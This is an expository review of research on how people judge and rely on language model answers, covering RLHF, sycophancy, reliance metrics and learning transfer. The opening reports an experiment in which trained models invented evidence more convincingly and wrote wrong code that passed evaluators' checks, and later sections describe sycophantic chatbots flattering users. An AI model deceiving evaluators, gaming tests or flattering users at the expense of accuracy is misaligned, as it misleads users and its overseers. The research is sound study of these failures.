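The Llama model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and evaluators had three minutes to decide whether an answer was correct. The DeepSeek model wrote programs, which evaluators had ten minutes to check. Wen and colleagues trained the Llama model once with a reward model based on Arena votes and once with a reward model based on people's judgments of similar arguments. They didn't have enough human judgments of programs, so they rewarded the DeepSeek model when its programs passed their two easiest tests, which roughly matched how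 the evaluators checked code.

After training, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, although correctness barely changed. The false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, went up in all three cases:

| Training reward | Before training | After training | Increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
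| Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 |
| Two easiest program tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

The Llama model invented evidence both before and after training, but did so more convincingly after. The trained DeepSeek model wrote programs that were harder to read and that passed the few tests evaluators thought of, even when the programs were wrong.

These numbers are now mainly of historical interest, partly because the models are so old and partly because the training had serious flaws. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and found that it cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were never given the passages. Since neither the model nor the reward model could identify the right answers, training could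 improve little except persuasiveness.

Chandna and colleagues reran the Arena version with the full passages and a newer Llama model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. The missing text doesn't fully explain the original result, because that pattern also disappeared when they used the newer model with the shortened passages, though accuracy stayed near chance. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two versions, but they found that the code had cut off roughly a third of the programming problems.

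Wen and colleagues' experiment is therefore weak evidence about what normal training does, but better evidence about the evaluators. People with a few minutes to check an answer accepted many more wrong answers from a model that had learned to argue well, regardless of how it learned to do so.

### Ratings after use

Planorama's users judged plans before trying them. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, found little sign that ratings follow performance more closely once people have used a model. They gave each of 162 people one of six GPT and Claude models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4. A web page first introduced the model, but for two-thirds of the participants it described a stronger or weaker model than the one they would use.

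Participants then worked with the model to recreate an image, write a job application message and invent funny acronyms. Before they started, those who expected a stronger model than they got rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, and those who expected a weaker one rated it 4.79. The gap shrank with use but didn't close. GPT-5 scored the finished work, and its scores depended on which model people had actually used. The web page had no clear effect on the scores, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest effect.

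How much people's opinions changed was almost unrelated to the quality of their work. The standardised coefficients were −0.01 for usefulness and ease of use and 0.11 for intelligence, neither statistically significant. Opinions rose when people felt that the model had met their expectations (0.47 and 0.50) or became more confident about working with it (0.47 and 0.36). Part of this contrast may come from poor measurement of quality. GPT-5's scores correlated at only 0.30 with those of human raters, who agreed with each other no better. Noisy scores make any link with quality look weaker.

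Morabito and colleagues extend their conclusion to the votes behind public leaderboards. This seems too strong for Arena, which hides the models' names until after the vote, although some voters may recognise a model by its style. The finding applies more directly to satisfaction surveys and ratings inside a product, where users know which model they are using and have usually heard something about it.

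### Agreeable models

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user, even when this makes its answers less accurate. Preference labels encourage it if people like agreement for its own sake. Suppose the student from the first section gets 3/7 for 2/3 + 1/4 by adding the numerators and the denominators. One chatbot praises the method, while another points out that 3/7 is smaller than 2/3, so it can't be the sum. If 60% of labelers choose the praise, a reward model that fits their choices will score the praise higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training then pushes the chatbot towards praise in such cases, even though 40% of the labelers preferred the correction.

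Several experiments suggest that people like agreement. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people talked to a chatbot about conflicts in their relationships. Those given a sycophantic chatbot trusted it more and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher, although it made them less willing to repair the relationship. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose one to continue with. More than half (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected from an even split. They mostly said that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than people who chose the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

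*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions, and the others were instructed to put accuracy before agreement, to be mildly agreeable, or to be strongly agreeable. All four scored 53% to 54% on a general knowledge test. But when a scripted user kept arguing against the model's answers, the accuracy-first version ended with the right answer 82% of the time, the ordinary version 60%, and the strongly agreeable version 9%.

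Two hundred people each discussed three policy questions, such as a ban on single-use plastics, with one of these versions. Average satisfaction was 3.76 out of 5 for the accuracy-first version and 4.41 for the ordinary one. The agreeable versions scored no higher than the ordinary one. In a separate study, 198 people revised emails using feedback from one of the four versions. A model judged the final drafts, and there was no detectable difference in quality between versions.

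The low ratings don't show that people prefer wrong answers. The policy questions had no right answers, so participants had little chance to notice that one version was more accurate. The instructions also affected the chatbot's tone, so Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement or how the chatbot expressed it.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) collected ratings and results in the same tasks, and their findings were more reassuring. Each of the 1,500 participants made ten decisions from a set of 30, which included investments, probability estimates and sharing money with others. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided without a chatbot, after talking to an ordinary one, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

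The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, and was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's leaning than one that didn't. Yet it improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a right answer. It also drew people away from their initial leanings on average, although 82% of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted the opposite. Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot's useful information outweighed its flattery. The more sycophantic chatbot did less to draw people away from their leanings, and participants found it less useful and less enjoyable.

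Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that ordinary chatbots are already about as agreeable as people want, which would make the two results compatible. More flattery would then win no extra approval, and less might lose some. Preference labels would keep a developer from building an extremely flattering chatbot, but they would also discourage making one more willing to disagree. Conlon and Schwardmann didn't test a less sycophantic chatbot, so we don't know whether people would have made better decisions with one.

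### What quick votes may miss

The evidence against preference labels comes largely from quick judgments. Planorama's users compared plans they hadn't tried, for questions with a 180-second limit, and Wen and colleagues' evaluators had between three and ten minutes. With a few hours, people might have tested the program properly or noticed that one basketball plan had easier arithmetic. Developers' preference labels are often quick judgments too, so the experiments are relevant to current practice. They are much less informative about what people would prefer after careful thought.

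The experiments also tend to use tasks with known correct answers. Balepur and colleagues defined a helpful plan as one that led to a quick and correct answer. That is reasonable for trivia but would make no sense for a poem or a letter of condolence, whose quality depends largely on whether the reader likes it. Measuring results is also expensive. The Planorama study cost about $4,000 for 300 questions, all with known answers.

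Even where researchers can measure success, they may want to keep preferences as a second signal. Balepur and colleagues warn that optimising only for helpfulness could be paternalistic. The researchers in the mnemonic study trained their final model on ratings and choices as well as learning results, partly because a bizarre or offensive mnemonic can still be memorable.

It is unclear how much more reliable considered preferences would be. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compared people's choices about when to use AI for writing with their later explanations. Participants ranked urgency as the most important reason, but it had almost no correlation with their choices, while the effort a piece of writing required had a correlation of 0.60. People can misreport their reasons and still judge results well, so this finding doesn't show how reliable considered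 preferences are. A fairer test would let people use both kinds of help on similar problems, show them how well they did with each, and then ask which they would choose.

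## How well people reason while the model is available

Everyone in the Planorama experiment worked from a plan, so Balepur and colleagues could compare plans but couldn't show how much having one helped. To measure what a model adds, researchers need to score the person alone, the model alone, and the person with the model on the same questions.

Suppose people get 50% of questions right alone, the model gets 80%, and people using the model get 70%. The model has raised their accuracy by 20 points, but they would have done better by copying its answers. Researchers call it complementary performance when a person and a model together do better than either does alone, and it is hard to achieve. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) cites eight studies in which people with an AI system did worse than the system alone.

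*Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) reports an early comparison of this kind, from a project called HALIE. Crowd workers took quizzes drawn from 30 MMLU questions, with a model's help on half of each quiz. On nutrition questions, people did best with help from a small version of GPT-3, the model that did worst alone. Each subject had only six questions, and Lee and colleagues note that such reversals were in the minority.

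In *Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions*, Collins, Jiang and colleagues (2023) built a platform called CheckMate, on which people ranging from undergraduates to professors used three OpenAI models to prove theorems. Participants rated each reply for correctness and helpfulness, and the two ratings correlated at 0.83. Exceptions included a reply full of errors that still set out the structure of a proof, and correct replies too wordy to be much use. Some participants who doubted they could solve a problem alone rated wrong replies as completely correct. Evaluators can detect this kind of mistake by scoring people's own answers against a key, but not from the ratings.

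### Turning benchmark questions into conversations

ChatBench scaled up the HALIE comparison. Chang and colleagues selected 396 MMLU questions on conceptual physics, moral scenarios and three levels of mathematics, and checked them for errors. In the main study, each of 650 crowd workers answered three questions alone and nine with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b. Workers earned $5 plus 10 cents per correct answer. They had to send the chatbot at least one message and couldn't copy and paste the question, but otherwise used it however they liked.

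In the answer-first condition, people answered each of the nine questions alone before opening the chatbot. This shows how the same person's answer changes, but thinking about the question first may change how people use the chatbot. In the direct-to-AI condition, people could use the chatbot immediately, as most presumably do at home, so the unaided answers to each question had to come from other people.

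The table shows some of the results. The model-alone scores are for free-text answers to the full question.

| Subject and model | Person alone | Model alone | Together, direct-to-AI | Together, answer-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school mathematics, GPT-4o | 41% | 85% | 70% | 73% |
| Conceptual physics, GPT-4o | 55% | 97% | 84% | 84% |
| High school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8b | 45% | 64% | 62% | 64% |
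| Conceptual physics, Llama-3.1-8b | 46% | 62% | 67% | 73% |
| Moral scenarios, Llama-3.1-8b | 79% | 49% | 72% | 74% |

GPT-4o helped people a lot in mathematics and physics, but they still did worse than the model alone. People using Llama in physics came closest to complementary performance, though their lead over the model was not statistically significant. Llama was much worse than people on moral scenarios, and they seem to have ignored many of its wrong answers.

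The model's accuracy on a question only weakly predicted how much it helped people answer it, with a correlation of 0.26 in the direct-to-AI condition and 0.27 in the answer-first condition. The model's accuracy correlated somewhat more strongly with the accuracy people reached using it, at 0.45 and 0.46. These correlations are low partly because few people answered each question, which adds noise. But Chang and colleagues estimate that the higher pair would have been about 0.9 if people with the chatbot had been as accurate as the model on every question.

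The correlations with improvement are low partly because some questions leave little room for it. If 95% of people can already answer a question, even a perfect model can add only 5 percentage points. A prediction of assisted accuracy should therefore use both the person's and the model's unaided scores. Chang and colleagues tried this with a linear formula, and its predictions correlated with people's accuracy at 0.63 in the direct-to-AI condition and 0.55 in the answer-first condition. These correlations are higher but still leave most of the variation unexplained.

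### Where the conversations went wrong

Chang and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the conversations to find out why they differed from the benchmark. The user restated the question almost exactly, got an answer and submitted it in only 34% of the conversations.

GPT-4o alone answered some ChatBench questions correctly in all 50 attempts, but people using it still got these questions wrong more than 300 times. In 36% of these conversations, GPT-4o gave the right answer but the user submitted a different one. It gave a wrong answer in 21% and no clear answer in 43%. Many users had asked a related but different question or left out something the model needed. For example, one question was which of four numbers could not round to 500. A user who typed only "How do I round to the nearest hundred?" would get a correct rule but could still misapply it.

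Rewording the question sometimes helped too. Some people reached the right answer on questions the model nearly always got wrong when tested alone, and in almost half of those cases the model had given them the answer.

In the answer-first condition, people corrected 54% of their wrong answers after using the chatbot and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. These figures may slightly overstate the chatbot's benefit, because some people would have corrected themselves on a second attempt without it, and no group made a second attempt alone.

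The ban on copying and pasting probably made the conversations worse. Chang and colleagues defend it by arguing that people with a question of their own have nothing to paste. That is fair for someone who thinks of a physics problem themselves, but a student with a homework sheet can paste or photograph the whole question. For homework, the free-text score may be closer to what people would achieve.

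### Medical advice for the public

The gap between model and user was much larger in a randomized experiment by Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*. They gave 1,298 people in Britain written descriptions of medical problems, drawn from a set of ten, and asked what condition might be responsible and what kind of care to seek. Participants used either one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+) or any source they would normally use at home.

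| | Models alone (average) | People with a model | 
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Less than 34.5% |
| Chose the right level of care | 56.3% | Less than 44.2% |

People with a model did no better than the control group on either measure, even though the model could identify 95% of conditions. Without the control group, a reader might assume from that figure that the model helped.

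Bean and colleagues traced the failures to both the people and the models. People often left out important symptoms. The models often mentioned a relevant condition among several possibilities, but people didn't always pick it out or include it in their answer. The models were also sensitive to wording. Two people described the symptoms of the same kind of brain haemorrhage in similar terms, but one was told to rest in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

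Part of the gap comes from the test itself. The models alone got the full written description, in which someone had already selected the relevant facts, while the participants had to decide what to pass on. The participants were also acting out someone else's illness, and a person in real pain might describe it better, or might panic and describe it worse. All three models are old, and a newer one that asked more follow-up questions might get more of the facts. But the model-alone score would not show that improvement, because at 94.9% it can hardly rise.

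### What joint accuracy hides

People's accuracy with a model is also a poor measure of how well they judge its advice. In an invented example, a model is right on 80% of questions. Its users follow right advice 90% of the time. Whenever they don't follow the advice, they get the question right half the time. Only how often they follow wrong advice varies.

| Per 100 questions | Follow 80% of wrong advice | Follow 30% of wrong advice |
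|---|---|---|
| Correct answers after right advice (80 questions) | 76 | 76 |
| Correct answers after wrong advice (20 questions) | 2 | 7 |
| Total correct | 78 | 83 |

The general formula is

accuracy = p[a + (1 − a)q] + (1 − p)(1 − w)q

where p is the model's accuracy, a and w are how often people follow right and wrong advice, and q is their accuracy when they don't follow it.

One group accepts most of the model's mistakes and the other rejects most of them, yet their total scores differ by only five points. A study would need roughly 1,000 answers from each group to detect that difference reliably, but fewer than 20 per group if it counted only responses to wrong advice. The difference in total scores becomes smaller and harder to detect as models improve. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the same two groups would score 90.75% and 92%.

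### Advice made wrong on purpose

A good model makes few mistakes to study, so the three experiments in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) introduced mistakes deliberately. The experiments involved 1,372 people and used seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. In a puzzle of this type, a mug and a spoon cost 11 dollars together, the mug costs 10 dollars more than the spoon, and the task is to find the price of the spoon. Many people would say 1 dollar, but then the mug would cost 11 dollars and the total would be 12. The correct answer is 50 cents.

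Participants with access to the assistant, a version of GPT-4o, could consult it or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each puzzle, with a short explanation. The first experiment had 359 participants and took place in a laboratory. Participants without the assistant got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with it got 71.0% right when its advice was right, about 25 points higher, and 31.5% when its advice was wrong, about 14 points lower (the paper's summary gives 15).

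These averages include the puzzles, nearly half of the total, on which people never opened the assistant. When people consulted it, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. They reserve "cognitive offloading" for cases in which people keep thinking about the task. In practice, they counted a response as surrender if the person consulted the assistant, got wrong advice and followed it. Across the three experiments, people followed the advice in 73.2% of the consultations where it was wrong.

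That figure probably overstates the harm, because many people would have given the same wrong answer without the advice. In the first experiment, people opened the assistant on 52.8% of the puzzles with wrong advice, and accuracy on all such puzzles fell by 14.3 points. If the assistant's availability made no difference when people didn't open it, accuracy fell by 14.3/0.528, or about 27 points, on the puzzles where they did. So, as a rough estimate, in 100 consultations with wrong advice, people followed it about 80 times but gave only about 27 fewer correct answers than they would have without it. In most of the other cases where they followed it, they would have been wrong anyway.

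The measure also can't show how much people scrutinised the advice. Someone who tried to check the spoon's price but made a mistake would count as having surrendered, just like someone who copied the price without reading the explanation.

### Time pressure, pay and feedback

In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without the assistant, this time limit lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people who used the assistant at least twice, the limit lowered accuracy from 80.0% to 71.3% when the advice was right and from 20.4% to 12.1% when it was wrong. Time pressure had no clear effect on how well people distinguished right advice from wrong.

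Shaw and Nave conclude that correct advice protects people against time pressure, but it seems more accurate to say that it raised scores by enough to make up for the lost time. In the pooled data from all three experiments, time pressure lowered scores by 13.5 points both without the assistant and with correct advice. Hurried users with correct advice did outscore unhurried people without the assistant, but these users had chosen to consult it, so they may differ from the others in ways that matter.

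Some of the 450 participants in the third experiment earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right.

| | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected wrong advice when they consulted the assistant | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Followed right advice when they consulted it | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Accuracy without the assistant | 42.4% | 64.2% |
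| Accuracy with right advice available | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Accuracy with wrong advice available | 30.7% | 45.5% |

People followed more of the right advice and less of the wrong, so they became more selective rather than just more suspicious. They still followed wrong advice more often than they rejected it, and the gap between their accuracy with right advice and with wrong advice shrank only from about 38 to 35 points. The experiment can't separate the effect of pay, which gives people a reason to check, from that of feedback, which also shows them that this particular assistant is often wrong.

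In the first experiment, participants who trusted AI more followed more of the assistant's wrong advice, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed less of it. Access to the assistant made people more confident, even though about half of its advice was wrong.

### When following the model is reasonable

Shaw and Nave themselves say that surrender is "not inherently irrational", since relying on a better-informed system can be the best policy. In the invented example, someone who always copied a model that is right 80% of the time would score 80%, which beats the 78% scored by people who rejected a fifth of its mistakes and a tenth of its correct answers. A person who rejects a tenth of the correct answers has to reject more than 40% of the mistakes to do better than copying.

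Even Shaw and Nave's unreliable assistant did some good. With right and wrong advice equally common, people who had access to it in the first experiment got about 51% of the puzzles right, against 46% for those without it. They also had no warning that it would be wrong so often, and presumably treated it like the chatbots they already knew. (With pay and feedback in the third experiment, this advantage disappeared, because people did so much better alone.)

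Checking an answer also takes effort, and participants in the first experiment earned nothing extra for being right. Participants rejected advice more often in the third experiment, which suggests that many people can catch such mistakes when they have a reason to. Missing them on a puzzle with no reward for accuracy is weak evidence that people would miss them when their own money or health is at stake.

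Still, deferring makes sense only when the model is more accurate than the person on the question at hand, and a model that is more accurate on average may not be in every area. In ChatBench, people who always copied Llama's answers to moral scenarios would have scored 49%, about 30 points lower than people scored alone. Deferring also makes little sense for someone who is trying to learn, because how well they perform later without the model matters more than today's answer.

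Researchers disagree about whether always following an accurate system counts as appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, say it doesn't, however good the results, because the person is only complying. On their view, people rely appropriately only if they can tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. Guo and colleagues instead ask what a rational person would do with the same information. By this standard, if nothing in that information distinguishes the model's mistakes from its correct answers, and the model is right more often than the user, then always following it is appropriate.

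Guo and colleagues' definition seems fairer for judging someone's decisions, because people aren't faulted for mistakes they had no way to detect. It is less useful for evaluating whether a model supports reasoning, since a user who understands nothing about the problem can satisfy it perfectly. Raees and Papangelis's definition is closer to what a teacher would want, but under it a sensible decision can count as a failure just because the advice turned out to be wrong.

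### What a test of appropriate reliance needs

To tell reliance from agreement, a test has to record the person's own answer before showing the advice. If someone who already thinks the spoon costs 1 dollar hears the same from the assistant and then submits it, nobody can say whether the advice had any influence. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes a scheme that sorts the informative cases into four outcomes:

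| First answer | Advice | Keeps first answer | Switches to the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct AI reliance |

Relative self-reliance is the share of top-row cases in which people keep their right answer, and relative AI-reliance is the share of bottom-row cases in which they switch to the model's right answer. A person who always copied the model would score zero on the first and 100% on the second, and someone who always ignored it would score the reverse. A single combined accuracy figure might not distinguish between them.

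Asking people for their own answer first may make them think harder than they usually would. In ChatBench, accuracy was mostly similar whether people answered first or went straight to the AI, which is somewhat reassuring. But the two groups could still rely on the AI differently, as the invented example shows. A cautious researcher would include a direct-to-AI group as a check, even though its reliance is harder to measure.

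The test also needs to include enough wrong advice to measure how people respond to it, and participants need some way of knowing how often the advice is wrong. Otherwise, people who expect a good assistant but get one that is wrong half the time may look gullible when they are only misinformed about its accuracy. A researcher could tell participants the model's accuracy at the start, or let them learn it from feedback on practice questions.

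Judging whether deferring to the model was reasonable requires a benchmark for what people could have achieved. Guo and colleagues define a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the model's answer when it differs from their own. They calculate the best score anyone could expect by choosing between the two answers with the information available.

Suppose a person and a model disagree on 100 questions with two options each. Sixty are about arithmetic, and the model is right on 48 of them. Forty are about the person's home town, and the model is right on only 12. Always following the model gives 60 correct answers, and never following it gives 40. Someone who knows only the topic of each question does best by following the model on arithmetic but not on the town, which gives 48 + 28 = 76 correct answers.

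Two users could fall short of this in different ways:

- Anna follows the model on all the arithmetic questions and on a random half of the town questions. She can expect 48 + 6 + 14 = 68 correct answers.
- Ben follows it 60 times, which is the ideal number, but on 52 arithmetic questions and 8 town questions, chosen at random within each topic. He can also expect 68.

Anna follows the model too often, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss, while Ben follows it on the wrong questions, which they call discrimination loss. They express both losses as a fraction of the gap between the best possible score and the score of the better fixed policy. Here the gap is 76 − 60 = 16 points, and each user loses half of what they could have gained by choosing well. To improve, Anna may only need to know how accurate the model is, while Ben may need an incentive to look more closely or a display that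 makes the relevant information clearer.

This approach can also account for how serious mistakes are, because points can stand for money or health instead of correct answers. A researcher could subtract points for the time and effort spent checking. If it takes ten minutes to verify an answer that matters very little, the best policy may be to accept it unchecked.

Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a sequential design, in which people typically answer, see the AI's advice and then answer again. Seven studies reported that their attempts to improve reliance had a positive effect, five reported a negative effect and six found no clear effect. Nearly all the participants were novices, who may lack the knowledge to spot a mistake however carefully they look.

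Neither of the experiments described earlier with puzzles or benchmark questions fully meets the standard. Chang and colleagues recorded people's first answers in one condition, but their figures for corrected and spoiled answers don't separate right advice from wrong. Shaw and Nave controlled the advice but didn't ask for an answer before people saw it. An experiment could show how much of the "surrender" was a mistake if it recorded first answers, controlled the advice, told people how accurate the model was and paid them for correct answers.

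Even that experiment would measure people's decisions rather than their understanding. Two people could both get full marks for reliance by rejecting the answer that the spoon costs 1 dollar, one because she did the sum and the other because he has noticed that the assistant is bad at puzzles about prices.

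## How to define a gain in the user's understanding

Someone can reject a wrong answer to one puzzle and still be unable to solve the next one alone. To find out whether a model improved a person's understanding, researchers have to test that person later without the model and compare the score with what it would have been otherwise. The result depends on what the model is compared with, how long researchers wait before the test, whether the questions are new, and what people may look up while answering. Two sound studies of the same chatbot can therefore report opposite results if they make these choices differently.

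*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) turns these choices into definitions and an experimental plan. The working paper covers only the use of AI to check whether claims are true, but most of its reasoning also applies to a student learning fractions.

### Comparator, delay, questions and resources

A comparison can show what a chatbot adds only if the groups otherwise do much the same thing. If one group practises with ChatGPT for two hours and another listens to a one-hour lecture, a higher score in the first group could come from the chatbot, the practice or the extra hour. Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026), in *Color Me Confounded*, looked for such differences in the experiments behind two meta-analyses, which had reported average benefits of 0.70 and 0.87 standard deviations (the latter was retracted in April 2026). Many of the experiments combined ChatGPT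 with other changes in teaching, or described the groups too vaguely to tell. Weidlich, Gašević and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT in education. An effect in search of a cause*, audited some of the same experiments and found that only a small minority explained what both groups did and used a valid measure of learning.

Even when comparators are well matched, the choice between them changes what a study measures. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) distinguishes business as usual, meaning whatever students would do without AI, from active alternatives such as structured note-taking. Students using a chatbot could well learn more than they would under business as usual but less than they would by taking structured notes.

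The delay matters because people forget. Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, give the example of a student who crams the night before a test, does well, and can't use the material later. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, access to AI raised unaided test scores by 7.2 percentage points right after studying and by 3.9 points a week later. Trattner suggests a delay of 7 to 14 days, and longer for tools people will use repeatedly, since a test after one week can't show what people retain after several months.

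If the test repeats a claim from the practice session, a participant may simply remember the verdict. Trattner therefore asks for new claims and for checks that none is a paraphrase of an old one.

A test without AI counts as unaided whether participants use a search engine or work from memory. The two versions measure different abilities, so researchers have to say which they used. For example, a participant who has learned to look up who funded a study can show it only if she has access to the web. Lawson and colleagues liken a test that allows ChatGPT to an open-book exam, where higher scores are weak evidence of what students learned.

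### Near and far transfer

New questions can be more or less similar to the ones people practised on. A later preprint, *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026), gives the example of a claim that a sports drink improves the performance of adults who don't exercise regularly, when the only evidence is a trial in trained athletes. The right response is to withhold judgment, because a finding may not hold for people unlike those in the study.

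In near transfer, the new problem resembles the practised one in both subject and structure. For example, a person might read that a protein bar helps inactive adults recover from a long walk, when the only evidence is again a trial in trained athletes. The student who moves from 2/3 + 1/4 to 3/5 + 1/4 is also attempting near transfer.

Far transfer means applying the same strategy to a different subject. The preprint tests this with a claim that an app improves reading in adults learning a second language, but the only trial was in children. Only the rule about who took part carries over from the sports drinks example.

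Trattner's working paper also has an intermediate level, which keeps the subject but changes the kind of evidence. An example would be a survey showing that people who buy the sports drink run faster. Fast runners may simply buy more sports drinks, and applying the rule about who took part would not reveal this flaw.

Even these three levels are a simplification. *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002), a review of a century of research, argues that transfer can vary along nine dimensions, and that summarizing far transfer with a single effect size is therefore misguided. A study that finds near transfer has not shown that people can apply what they learned more widely.

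A person might fail the reading-app question because she has forgotten the rule, or because she remembers it but doesn't notice that it applies. A test that names the rule and asks her to use it would measure only her memory of it. Asking only for a verdict also tests whether she recognises that the rule applies. The preprint's mathematical model covers memory for a rule, but it doesn't yet explain how people choose the right rule when a new claim offers ambiguous cues. Its results so far come from simulations.

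### The proposed experiment

Participants in the working paper's experiment first judge some claims without AI, which gives a baseline. The researchers then assign them at random to one of four practice conditions:

| Condition | What participants do | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-first AI | See the AI's verdict and explanation before judging the claim | Represents a chatbot that simply answers |
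| Evidence-first AI | See the evidence and record a judgment before the AI gives the same verdict and explanation | Shows whether a different order leaves people better prepared |
| Active practice | Check similar claims with the same sources but no AI | Shows what people learn from the work that AI may replace |
| No additional practice | Spend the same amount of time on something unrelated | Shows what practice adds |

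("Answer-first" refers here to the AI's answer. In ChatBench it referred to the person's.)

Participants then take an immediate test on new claims. People in the two AI conditions have the tool for a randomly chosen subset of these claims. After the delay, everyone judges another set of new claims without AI but with the same other resources.

The immediate test gives participants practice, and those who have the tool for part of it also get more advice. Trattner's solution is to let a random part of each group skip the immediate test, which requires more participants. A smaller study could drop that test and measure only the delayed result.

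The two AI conditions differ in more than order, because people who must judge first also put in more effort and may feel more responsible for the answer. A difference in results would therefore show which condition works better, but not why.

### Two formulas

The Epistemic Transfer Effect is the difference in delayed unaided accuracy between two practice conditions. In slightly simplified notation:

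ETE(c, k; τ, d, b, q) = E[Y_later(c) − Y_later(k)]

- c is the practice condition of interest, such as answer-first AI, and k is the comparator, such as active practice.
- Y_later(c) is 1 if a participant would judge a claim correctly in the delayed test after condition c, and 0 if not. Y_later(k) is the same for condition k.
- E is the average over the people and claims that the study is about.
- τ is the delay, d is the transfer distance, and b stands for the non-AI resources available during the test.
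- q stands for any tests and feedback that participants receive along the way.

Nobody can go through both conditions as a beginner, so researchers never observe both values of Y for the same person. They rely on random assignment to make the groups comparable, as in the Planorama experiment.

Tool-Removal Cost is the difference in immediate accuracy with and without the tool:

TRC(c; π, b) = E[Y_now(c, 1) − Y_now(c, 0)]

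- Y_now(c, 1) is 1 if a participant who has just finished condition c would judge a claim correctly with the tool, and 0 if not. Y_now(c, 0) is the same without the tool.
- π is the rule that decides which claims come with the tool, and so how much help a participant has already had when she reaches a given claim.
- c and b mean the same as before, and E is the average over participants, the claims in the immediate test and the help they have already had.

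Trattner acknowledges that the name "Tool-Removal Cost" is misleading. A high value could mean only that the tool is very accurate, not that people have lost a skill or become dependent. Even people who learned a lot during practice could still do much better with the tool than without it.

This measurement requires making the tool available at random. Trattner illustrates this with a study he worked on, in which 552 American adults practised checking health claims. In the immediate test, people in the AI conditions always had help with the first four claims and never with the last four. Accuracy fell from 88.6% to 69.2% in the answer-first group and from 92.1% to 64.3% in the evidence-first group. Tiredness may have caused some of the fall, and practice during the test may have hidden part of the tool's benefit, so neither gap is an estimate of Tool-Removal Cost.

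### One result, two comparators

In Trattner's hypothetical example, delayed accuracy is 70% after AI practice, 70% after active practice and 60% after no additional practice. People who practised with AI also score 20 points higher on the immediate test when they have the tool, for instance 90% against 70%.

| Comparator | Calculation | Epistemic Transfer Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Active practice | 70 − 70 | 0 points |
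| No additional practice | 70 − 60 | +10 points |

If people score 70% after practising with AI, one newspaper could report no gain and another a 10-point gain in accuracy, because they compared that score with different baselines.

The right comparison depends on the decision. A school deciding whether to replace ordinary exercises with a chatbot needs the comparison with active practice, which shows no gain. A news site that offers readers a fact-checking assistant would care more about the 10-point gain, because most of its readers would not otherwise practise.

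Trattner uses "verification on loan" for cases where people do better than a named comparison group while using the tool, but the two groups' delayed scores are equivalent. In the example, the people who used the tool keep a gain of 10 points, as much as those who practised alone, although the phrase suggests that they lost their whole gain. Finding no difference from active practice in delayed scores could even be a good result if practice with AI took half as long, but an experiment that gives every group the same amount of time can't show this.

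### Why "no significant difference" is not "no difference"

The zero in the example is a true average, but a real study would have only an estimate. A small or noisy study will usually produce a nonsignificant result whether or not a real difference exists, so a nonsignificant difference doesn't show that two groups are the same, though researchers often conclude that it does.

*Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains how to test for equivalence. Researchers first decide how large a difference in either direction would have to be to matter, which sets an upper and a lower bound. They then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a difference above the upper bound and one to rule out a difference below the lower bound. Both tests pass at the usual 5% level exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the bounds.

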